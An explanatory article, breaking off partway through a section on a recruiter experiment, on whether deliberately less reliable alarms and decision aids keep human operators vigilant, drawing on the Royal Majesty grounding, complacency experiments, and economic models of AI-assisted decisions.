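# Deliberately imperfect alarms and decision aids as a way to keep operators vigilant

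## Why people stop checking reliable automation

Deliberate degradation means making an alarm or decision aid less accurate or less consistent than it could be, in order to change how its user behaves. An aid here is any automated alarm, monitor or recommender that supports a human decision, such as a stall warning in a cockpit, software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, or a program that suggests a drug dose. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, so they miss its rare failures. An aid that erred a little more often, or that made deliberate, controlled errors, might keep them checking. Whether it would, and with what drawbacks, depends on why they stopped.

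### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone and ignores wind and current. The autopilot steered by that estimate for the rest of the voyage while an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off its track. The next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

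The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lists many clues that the crew passed over. The GPS receiver chirped for one second when it lost the satellites and from then on showed two small codes, SOL and DR, on its screen in the chart room. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from that same screen and did not notice the codes. A second receiver, which used land-based radio signals, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes without confirming it by eye; it was probably a different buoy, miles to the west. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts then reported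 red lights and, later, blue and white water dead ahead, but he only acknowledged the reports and did nothing about them.

It is debatable how much of this the machine's good record explains. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, and suggested that three and a half years of dependable GPS may have persuaded them that they didn't need a second source of position. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had foreseen the problem and warned in its manual that it could happen that "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system". But the equipment was also badly designed. The crew depended on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS had itself fallen back on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm stayed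 silent. The NTSB judged that a loud, continuous alarm on the receiver would have alerted the officers soon after departure. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge*, a critical reading of the case, objects to the NTSB's phrase "single-point catastrophic failure", arguing that the gap between the believed and real positions grew slowly and that no single fault could have produced the outcome.

### Complacency, bias and trust

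Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than is warranted and so missing its failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. This usage goes back to psychologists such as Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) connects the bias with people's general preference for the least mental effort. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term to present-day AI systems, where it covers people who favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it.

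People who stop checking an aid can make two kinds of mistake. They make an omission error when they fail to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it, as the officers who waited for the position alarm did. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation from the aid, such as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose because the software proposed it.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA measured both with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half of whom flew with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the volunteers who had it responded far less often than those who had only their instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA report on the same question, gives accuracy on events where the aid did not err as 88.67% for people with it and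 83.68% for people without it. The aid was worth having most of the time, and deliberately making such an aid worse risks losing part of that gain.

Researchers also distinguish compliance, which is acting when the aid alerts, from reliance, which is not acting or checking while it is silent. Someone can do one without the other. For example, a nurse may ignore a monitor's constant beeping but still assume that a quiet monitor means a stable patient. Calibrated trust is trust that matches the aid's actual reliability, so both too much and too little trust are miscalibrated. The catch rate is the share of the aid's failures that the operator detects, and most proposals for deliberate degradation are meant to raise it.

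### How an alarm decides

An alarm sounds when a measurement, such as temperature or blood pressure, rises above a decision threshold. If there is a real problem, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If there is no problem, it either sounds (a false alarm) or correctly stays silent. Readings from normal and faulty states usually overlap, so no threshold avoids both misses and false alarms. The designer sets the balance between them by choosing the threshold.

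An invented example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose normal and faulty readings follow bell curves of the same width, the average faulty reading is two standard deviations above the average normal one, and 100 of every 100,000 readings come from a real fault.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the normal average) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alerts that are genuine |
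|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 15,850 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 2,273 | 2% |
| 3 | 16 | 84 | 135 | 11% |

The best threshold depends on how rare faults are and on what each error costs. If p is the probability of a fault, the alarm should sound when the reading is more likely under a fault than under normal conditions by at least the factor

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

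If there is one fault per thousand readings and a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, that factor is almost exactly 1, as in the top row of the table. A sensibly set alarm can therefore be wrong 199 of every 200 times it sounds.

Moving an alarm's threshold reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other, while the two bell curves stay where they are. Making the alarm less accurate instead moves the curves closer together, which increases at least one kind of error without reducing the other.

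### Where the attention goes

The most widely used explanation of complacency is based on how operators divide their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects, and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks has limited attention to divide among them. Manual tasks go wrong at once if neglected, but the automated task seems to run without help, so the operator attends to it less. The more reliable the automation has been, the less there is to draw the operator's attention back to it.

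In a 1993 experiment on constant and varying reliability, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that operators became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one, but not when monitoring was their only job. Eye-tracking studies reviewed by Merritt and colleagues found that operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not help, which suggests that operators need more than to have their eyes near the information. The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar observation about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Managers often make operators keep a log so that they will attend to a steady process, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hourly plotting on the Royal Majesty was a log of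 this kind.

Incident reports from working pilots also show lapses in monitoring. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the US confidential reporting scheme. The main problem was failure to monitor, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Mosier and colleagues searched the same database for incidents in which they suspected over-reliance on automation, and 77% of those involved a probable failure of vigilance, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). Both analyses include only flights that went wrong and that somebody chose to report, so they give little indication of how often pilots fail to monitor automation without consequence.

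Competing tasks explain only part of why people stop checking. The Royal Majesty's officers had a calm sea, good visibility and very little else to do. In a flight simulation by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, described by the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), pilots whom nobody interrupted reported thinking about something unrelated up to half the time. Overall, the pilots missed 25% of the altitude crossings they had to monitor. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that trust in a reliable system frees mental resources, which then go to unrelated thoughts, but they acknowledge that the causation may also run the other way. Bainbridge, drawing on laboratory work from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour. A remedy that helps the automated task compete with other tasks for attention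 may therefore do less for someone who is bored and has no other tasks.

### Is it wrong to check rarely?

In 2000, the engineering researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to describing operators' behaviour as complacent. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that doing so is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault. Their objection rests on the argument that it is not rational to check a system constantly when it hardly ever fails, and that a person who checks it exactly as often as is warranted will still miss some failures.

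A small calculation makes this precise. Let a system fail λ times per hour, where λ is small. Let each check cost c in time and attention, and let an unnoticed failure cost k for every hour it lasts. An operator who checks every T hours discovers a failure after T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

c/T + kλT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/kλ). If the system becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. An operator who keeps faithfully to that interval will never see a brief failure that begins and ends between two checks, and an investigator who looks only at the miss will call the operator complacent.

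Merritt and colleagues note that inferring complacency from missed failures is somewhat circular, because it defines the behaviour by its supposed result. They cite a proposal to compare how often people check with an optimal rate instead. That answers Moray and Inagaki in principle, but it requires values for λ, c and k, which researchers can set in a laboratory but which are seldom known on a hospital ward or a ship's bridge. Many experiments have continued to count missed or slowly detected failures, and a low catch rate in such an experiment does not by itself show that people were checking too little.

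The right interval between checks is easier to judge for the Royal Majesty than in most cases. Comparing two receivers takes a few moments and a grounding can kill people, so the interval should be short under any plausible assumptions. Traditional seamanship also already required two independent sources of position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the receivers twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate cross-checks.

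### Instructions, a second person and practice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether training or a second person would make people check automation more, comparing two-person crews with people working alone under different instructions. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and crews did no better than individuals on either kind. This result is more mixed than Parasuraman and Manzey's later summary, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Apparently people can learn to question a recommendation in front of them, but it is harder to learn to suspect a problem when the automation gives no alert, because nothing happens to prompt the suspicion.

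Making operators accountable has had similarly mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots from highly automated cockpits fly simulated scenarios, and telling some of them they would be held accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, did double-check more and were less likely to err. But this comparison was post hoc, and it may only show that careful pilots feel responsible. Some pilots also "remembered" cues that had never appeared and would have justified their actions, so pilots' own accounts are a poor guide to how much they checked.

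Complacency affects both novices and experts, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that simple practice does not overcome it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman designed a questionnaire to measure how prone a person is to complacency, which might make it possible to select better operators instead of trying to improve existing ones. In a study of 40 undergraduates that Gawron summarises, those with high scores did monitor worse, but this is weak evidence for using the questionnaire to select pilots or radiologists.

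Unlike these measures, which all target the person, deliberate degradation changes the machine, on the assumption that people who encounter failures more often will check more often. Experiments by Victor Riley, which Gawron also describes, cast doubt on that assumption. Students could choose whether to hand a sorting task to an automated system, and the proportion who used it did not fall after it had failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout its failure period.

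### Ways of making an aid imperfect

Proposals for deliberate degradation differ in what they alter and in whether the resulting error can reach the real world.

| Form | What changes | What happens if the user misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Varying reliability | The aid alternates between more and less accurate periods | A real fault goes unnoticed |
| Lower accuracy throughout | The aid is worse than it could be all the time | A real fault goes unnoticed |
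| Shifted alarm threshold | The aid gives more false alarms and fewer misses, or the opposite | Either a real fault goes unnoticed or the user acts on a false alarm |
| Failures shown in training | The aid fails in a simulator or an exercise | Nothing outside the exercise |
| Artificial targets | Fictional signals, such as the image of a weapon, appear among the material under inspection | Nothing, once the system has withdrawn the target |
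| Planted errors in live advice | Some alerts or recommendations are wrong on purpose | Nothing if somebody intercepts the error; otherwise real harm |

Artificial targets address a separate problem, the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Using them need not involve changing the aid, and they can also be added to material that a person inspects without one. Planted errors alter the aid's output and can be false alerts, missed alerts or wrong recommendations. A reliance drill plants such errors in an AI system's advice to test whether the user notices them.

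Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that people often suggested artificially raising the rate of signals to overcome lapses of vigilance, but that raising the rate of computer failure would be a mistake, "as the operator will then not trust the system". She cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions themselves anyway and also had to check the computer.

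The calculation about checking gives another reason, independent of trust, not to make an aid really fail more often. The hours a system spends in unnoticed failure are proportional to λT, the failure rate multiplied by the interval between checks. If the failure rate quadruples, an operator who checks at the best interval will halve that interval. Each failure then lasts half as long, but there are four times as many, so the hours of unnoticed failure double. Real degradation reduces those hours only if the operator increases checking by a larger factor than the increase in failures. An operator who was hardly checking at all might do so, but one who was already checking sensibly could not.

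Planted errors that someone can intercept can increase checking without adding real failures. If they make the aid seem to fail four times as often while its true failure rate stays the same, users check twice as often and the hours of unnoticed failure fall by half. The additional checks take time, and the planted errors may also affect the user's trust. The benefit depends on a complete record of what was planted and on enough time to undo the user's decision before it takes effect. An airport checkpoint can hold a bag while the screener is told that the knife on the screen was fictional, but a wrong dose cannot be undone once a nurse has injected it.

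## Reliability that changes over time

An aid whose reliability varies fails more often than it has to, so it can help only if its operator becomes much better at catching the failures. In the best-known experiment on this, operators whose aid had constant reliability missed about two failures in three, while those whose aid alternated between more and less reliable periods missed fewer than one in five. Later experiments mostly found the same advantage, but it remains unclear whether the variation caused it or whether people improved just because they saw more failures.

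### The 1993 experiment

An earlier attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory had not really worked. Prinzel (2002) recounts in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* that Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that helped them prevent collisions but failed twice in two hours. Participants were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh suspected that the session was too short and gave participants too little else to do.

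In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) therefore gave people other tasks to do. In two experiments, 40 participants worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, while software watched four engine gauges for them.

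*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) seems to be an earlier account of the main experiment, and it details the method used with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a malfunction pushed the pointer on one gauge away from the centre. Usually the software lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The researchers told participants to focus on the two manual tasks. They also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed, but not that its reliability might change.

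| Condition | Malfunctions the software fixed per block | Malfunctions left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Varying reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the two levels as 88% and 52%. The 52% must be an error, because the 1992 account and Prinzel both report 56.25%, and no whole number of malfunctions out of 16 equals 52%.

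According to the same review, operators caught 82% of the software's failures under varying reliability and 33% under constant reliability. In the 1992 account, the difference was not significant in the first ten-minute block but was significant in all eleven later blocks, and the varying group's catch rate stayed above 80% from the fifth block. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off to imitate a complete breakdown. The constant group then improved, but not to the level of the varying group. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task, because operators then detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

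The group with varying reliability monitored better without responding more slowly or doing worse at tracking and fuel management. At those catch rates, its members also missed fewer malfunctions than people whose software was consistently reliable, about 0.8 per block against 1.3, even though their own software failed more often.

The design probably made the contrast larger, because a malfunction that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds without any message to the participant. Someone who missed most of a steady aid's failures therefore could not find out how often it failed and could go on overestimating its reliability, whereas many real failures are more noticeable.

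### First impressions and learned habits

Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form an attitude to a device when they first meet it, and that attitude grows stronger each time the device behaves the same way. Prinzel quotes Langer as writing that "most of us don't reconsider what we mindlessly accepted earlier". Routine, repetition and very high or very low workload all encourage such commitments, and all of them can occur in a cockpit.

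The researchers reasoned that people would make up their minds early about software whose reliability stayed constant, even if that software was far from perfect. People whose software varied in reliability would keep an open mind. The researchers therefore expected the two groups to start out alike and diverge over time, and they did.

If consistency is what matters, the level of reliability should matter much less. The data fitted this too, somewhat to the researchers' surprise, as people with constantly poor software did no better than people with constantly good software. Parasuraman and colleagues used this result in 1992 to reject the simplest rival explanation, that people detect more failures when failures are more frequent. The group with constantly poor software had seven failures to find in every block, more than the varying group had on average, and still missed most of them.

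The evidence for Langer's mechanism is indirect, however, because the experiment measured what people detected, not what they had come to believe. Whether participants in the varying condition started with the good or the bad software also made no significant difference, though a theory about first impressions might predict that it would.

Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky complained that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs but had no strong psychological theory of it. Their paper, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), reproduces the effect with a computer model, a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Such a network can show complacency without modelling the operator's opinion of the machine. As long as software deals with most malfunctions, an off-centre pointer usually calls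 for no action from the operator, so the connection between seeing the pointer and pressing the key can weaken. Doing the task by hand for a while can strengthen it again.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. Under Langer's account, the aid has to be inconsistent. If the problem is instead that operators get too little practice in responding, a consistently mediocre aid might work just as well, because it also gives them plenty to respond to.

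### Does the variation matter, or only the failures?

The first replications came from the same research group. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre of the screen and compared six people whose software was constantly 87.5% reliable with six whose software alternated as before. Monitoring was again poor only in the constant group. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* also reports significantly fewer detections under constant reliability, among 24 non-pilots. The tasks and number of participants match those in the 1992 account, so this may not be a separate sample.

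Neither of these settles whether variation is needed. The 1997 experiment left out the constant low-reliability condition, on the grounds that earlier participants had done equally badly in both constant conditions. Without that condition, the experiment can't distinguish a benefit of variation from a benefit of seeing more failures.

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto assigned six participants to each of four conditions: constant high reliability, constant low reliability, and varying reliability that started either high or low (*HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* proceedings, Vincenzi, 2004). People with consistently highly reliable software again detected the fewest failures. But people with consistently unreliable software did about as well as those in the varying conditions, which contradicts the 1993 result.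 Bagheri and Jamieson thought the most likely reason was a difference in procedure, since they had not been able to obtain every detail of the original experiment.

They also compared the groups at equal reliability. In blocks where the software was good, people in the varying condition detected significantly more failures than people whose software was always good. When it was poor, variation made no significant difference, although the group whose software was always poor scored lower in 11 of the 12 blocks. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

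The difference in the good blocks may come from a habit of looking, or of responding, that the varying group carried over from the block before, rather than from variation itself. Both groups had the same two failures to find in those blocks, but except in the very first block, everyone in the varying condition had just spent ten minutes with software that failed seven times.

Other studies of the level of reliability have had mixed results. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people automation of constant low, moderate or high reliability and found more complacency when reliability was high, in line with the Toronto result. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people watched several automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They caught about the same proportion of failures at each level and divided their gaze almost equally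 among the displays. However, each person worked with all three levels at once, so failures on the least reliable display may have kept them attentive to the most reliable one.

In Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-tracking data, people using software whose reliability stayed high went longest between glances at the gauges. The interval grew over the first three blocks, as complacency would predict, but shrank again from the fourth, though their detection scores showed no corresponding change. Their trust ratings did not differ from the other groups', but the test had little statistical power. They also had the least confidence in their own monitoring, a result just short of significance. Perhaps they knew that the software was fallible, saw it fail very rarely, and concluded that they must be missing failures.

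On balance, the finding that steady, fairly high reliability leads to poor monitoring in this simulation is well supported. The claim that an aid's reliability must vary to prevent this rests largely on the constant-low group in the 1993 study, and the one direct attempt to repeat that comparison found the opposite. This matters to designers because alternating reliability is worth the trouble only if it improves monitoring more than the same number of failures spread evenly.

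### Pilots

Prinzel ran a version of the experiment at NASA with 30 people whose backgrounds were closer to a pilot's. Six held pilot certificates, 20 were training for a private licence, and four had spent a lot of time on Microsoft Flight Simulator. None had more than 110 flight hours. Before the main task, Prinzel split them into two equal groups by self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could do this kind of monitoring well. The two groups had performed equally well on a simple watching task.

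Prinzel scored monitoring with a measure that averages the hit rate and the rate of correctly not responding, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

A′ = [P(hit) + 1 − P(false alarm)]/2.

The average was 0.856 with varying reliability and 0.772 with constant reliability. Rearranging the formula gives hit rates minus false-alarm rates of 71% and 54%. This gap of 17 percentage points is useful, but far smaller than the 1993 gap of 49 points. It also came entirely from the less confident half of participants, who monitored worse under constant reliability. The more confident half did well under both conditions. If that holds generally, varying an aid's reliability would make the aid worse for all operators while improving monitoring for only some of them.

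Confidence also had a drawback. When the workload rose, participants could hand the tracking task to the automation, and 87% of the less confident half did so. None of the confident half did, and they performed worse in those periods.

Experienced pilots also miss more malfunctions when software monitors the gauges for them. In a US Navy collection, *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn compared 8 pilots with 12 nonpilots on the same simulation. The pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges without help, and about 55% of those that the automation missed. Nonpilots in the 1993 experiment had fallen much further, from over 75% to about 32%. The reliability of the pilots' software did not vary, so the comparison doesn't show whether variation would help them. Pilots also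 have less to gain from it than the students and volunteers in the studies that support variation.

### Handing the task back for a while

A related method keeps the aid's reliability the same but removes the aid from time to time. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which a task moves between person and machine as circumstances change. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested it over three 30-minute sessions with the same three tasks. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engine gauges unaided for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In a second group, only participants whose monitoring had by then fallen short of a set standard had to do so. In control groups, the automation ran throughout.

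An earlier account in the Morrison collection gives figures for 18 nonpilots. In the first 40 minutes, all groups caught about 35% of the automation's failures. After the period of manual control, the groups that had taken over the gauges caught about 62%, and both ways of deciding when to hand over worked about equally well. Pilots also improved, from a higher starting point. Temporary manual control is therefore one of the few countermeasures to complacency with a measured benefit in experienced pilots, at least in a simulator.

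The gain faded with time. In a further experiment, nonpilots took over the gauges twice, in the fifth and eighth of twelve blocks, and overall their detection after the first handover stayed better than before it. The researchers inferred that repeated handovers could keep performance up indefinitely, but two handovers in two hours are weak evidence for that.

Switching too often may also hurt performance. In a companion experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, automation took over tracking for two minutes at a time, and performance got worse as the number of switches rose. The analysis was preliminary, and people who were struggling may have asked for help more often. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks and found no significant loss in performance when people returned to manual control.

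A less obvious drawback of manual control is that people miss malfunctions the aid would have caught. Suppose the aid deals with 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, and operators working unaided catch 75%. A manual block then lets through 4 malfunctions, compared with 1.3 for the aid and an operator who catches 35% of what it misses. If that catch rate rises to 62% afterwards, about 0.5 fewer malfunctions get through per block. Making up for the extra misses therefore takes some 50 minutes, longer than the 40 minutes that remained in the first experiment. If the aid deals with only 9 in 16, the manual block adds no misses, because the aid and its inattentive operator were already letting through 4.6.

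With a good aid, then, the case for manual interludes depends less on everyday faults than on keeping the operator ready for a serious one. A designer can also schedule the interludes for times when a missed fault would do little harm. This is an advantage over varying the aid's reliability, where the operator does not know that the aid has become worse.

### From two hours in a laboratory to years in a cockpit

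The experiments with varying reliability lasted about two hours per person, so on a ten-minute cycle each participant experienced only a handful of swings. Someone who used such an aid every working day might come to regard the swings as a constant feature of it. Nothing obvious in Langer's account rules out people committing to the view that the aid is moderately reliable on average.

The experiment's failure rates are even harder to apply to real cockpits. The simulated engines had a malfunction every 38 seconds on average, and the software missed between 12 and 42 of them an hour. Suppose a cockpit aid fails once in 1,000 hours. If its designer increased the failure rate by the same factor as in the experiment, about 3.5, it would fail about once in 290 hours during its bad periods. The chance of a failure on a ten-hour flight would rise from 1% to about 3.5%. No pilot could notice the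 change, and most flights would still have no failure to learn from. To average one failure per ten-hour flight, the aid would have to fail a hundred times as often, which no airline would accept for a system that matters.

Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once. People were less likely to catch the failure late in the session than early on. This confirms that the problem exists at low failure rates, but it doesn't support varying reliability as a remedy, because operators who see only one failure don't experience a pattern of either constant or varying reliability.

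Recent experiments have mostly studied related problems. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used simulated air traffic control to study people who had two aids, one of which did more of the work. Having both could help when the more powerful aid failed and the simpler one remained reliable, but could do harm when both failed. The experiment varied the reliability of the simpler aid but did not change an aid's reliability over time.

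The 1993 participants also did not know that their software would change. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment with 60 people to estimate how large an unannounced loss of reliability has to be before half of the participants report a failure. The losses were 5% and 10%, from a starting level of 75% or 90%. Reliability changed by 31 percentage points in the 1993 experiment, which therefore gives little idea of what a smaller change would do.

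Announcing the swings in reliability would be more honest, but it would change what operators learn from them. A pilot who knew that the aid was in a poor period could check it closely until the period ended and then stop. The pilot would then be no better prepared than before for a genuine failure in a good period.

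## A less accurate aid throughout

The simplest form of deliberate degradation is an aid that is consistently less accurate than it could be. Users can know its accuracy from the start, and nobody has to schedule good and bad periods. In two economic models, people can make better decisions with such an aid than with a more accurate one, and an experiment with professional recruiters found some evidence of this effect. But that result is fragile, and a much larger study of fact-checkers found no benefit from making advice less informative.

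### The break-even rule

Suppose an aid catches a share r of all problems, and its operator catches a share h of the rest. The share that both miss is

(1 − r)(1 − h).

Now replace the aid with a worse one that catches only r′, and suppose the operator's catch rate rises to h′. Fewer problems get through only if

h′ > 1 − (1 − h)(1 − r)/(1 − r′).

If the new aid fails three times as often, the operator's own miss rate has to fall to less than a third of what it was.

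For the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, the rule implies that about 8% of malfunctions were missed with constantly good software (0.125 × 0.67) and about 5% with software whose reliability varied (0.28 × 0.18). But the 33% catch rate behind the first figure pools the groups with constantly good and constantly poor software. The constantly poor software dealt with only 56.25% of malfunctions, so if the same catch rate holds for the people using it, they let through about 29%, more than three times as many as those with constantly good software.

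Bagheri and Jamieson's later results were more favorable to consistently poor software, and its users did about as well as those whose software varied. But even a catch rate of 82% would barely have made up for the poor software, because the break-even rate for lowering the software's reliability from 87.5% to 56.25% is 81%.

Aids in real use often fail much less than this, which makes a less accurate aid harder to justify. For example, an aid might catch 99% of problems and its operator 33% of those it misses.

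| Aid's share of problems caught after degradation | Increase in failures | Operator must now catch more than |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2 times | 67% |
| 97% | 3 times | 78% |
| 95% | 5 times | 87% |
| 90% | 10 times | 93% |

With a 97% accurate aid, the operator would have to more than double the catch rate after seeing three failures per hundred problems instead of one, which is a lot to expect from such a small change in experience.

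How much less accurate an aid can be without more of its failures going uncaught depends on how many the operator can catch when fully attentive. If that limit is 80%, the aid can fail at most 3.3 times as often for an operator who now catches 33% of its failures, and at most twice as often for one who now catches 60%.

The rule leaves out the time that extra checking takes. It also leaves out a mistake that matters when an aid recommends a decision in every case, which is rejecting good advice. If the aid is right in a share a of yes-or-no decisions, and its user rejects a share w of the right advice and a share h of the wrong advice, then together they are right in a share

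a(1 − w) + (1 − a)h.

Greater suspicion of the aid tends to raise both h and w, so a higher catch rate does not guarantee better decisions.

### How better advice could lead to worse decisions

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a Harvard working paper, models a recruiter who has to judge whether a candidate is good. An AI provides a signal s between 0 and 1. For good candidates the signal has the density a·s^(a−1), and for weak ones a·(1−s)^(a−1), where a is now the AI's precision. When a = 1 the signal carries no information, and as a grows the signals for good candidates gather near 1 and those for weak candidates near 0. If a share p of candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one is good:

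P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter can follow the signal or investigate. Investigating always reveals the truth but lowers the recruiter's payoff by C, which is less than half the value of a correct decision. A rational recruiter investigates only when P lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range the signal is convincing enough to follow without investigating. A more precise AI produces convincing signals more often, so the recruiter investigates less and sometimes follows a convincing signal that is wrong.

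For example, let half of the candidates be good and let an investigation cost a tenth of what a correct decision is worth. The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates investigated | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Joint accuracy is perfect with either a worthless AI or a perfect one, and lower in between. For every 1,000 candidates, replacing the 85% accurate AI with the 75% accurate one avoids about 6 wrong decisions but adds about 310 investigations, which together cost as much as 31 correct decisions are worth. So an employer would want the less accurate AI only if someone else bore the cost of the extra investigations, or if a wrong decision hurt the employer much more than it hurt the recruiter.

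The left side of the U depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, which also makes a worthless AI as good as a perfect one. Dell'Acqua adopted it to keep the mathematics simple and expects a J-shaped curve if effort merely improves accuracy. The assumption also leads to a second theorem, that underrating the AI never makes people's decisions worse, because their extra checking always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than the person. But in the experiment, recruiters were right only about 72% of the time without help, and every AI was more accurate than that.

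Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about organisations. In their model, an AI identifies the organisation's best project with probability E. If it fails, the organisation depends on whether an employee has made the effort to learn which projects are good. The employee makes less effort as E rises, because the knowledge is less likely to matter. In their simplest example, in which the AI has the final say, the employee learns the projects' value with probability 1 − E, and the organisation receives the following share of the best possible payoff:

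E + α(1 − E)².

α is the value of the employee's favourite project to the organisation, relative to the best project. With α = 0.8, the organisation gets 0.80 without AI but only 0.69 with an AI for which E = 0.375. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to be better than no AI. The example also generously assumes that the employee always succeeds without an AI.

Athey and colleagues use the term "unreliable" for an AI whose developer keeps it below its feasible performance. For cases where the employee makes the final decision, they also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which sometimes recommends projects the employee especially dislikes so that the employee works harder to avoid falling back on its advice. Either design can be worthwhile only when the employee's effort responds strongly to the AI's quality, and the organisation would still prefer a perfect AI. The paper is theoretical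 and does not estimate how strongly effort responds in practice.

### The recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters and paid them an average of about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each had an hour to assess 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' decisions against the applicants' scores.

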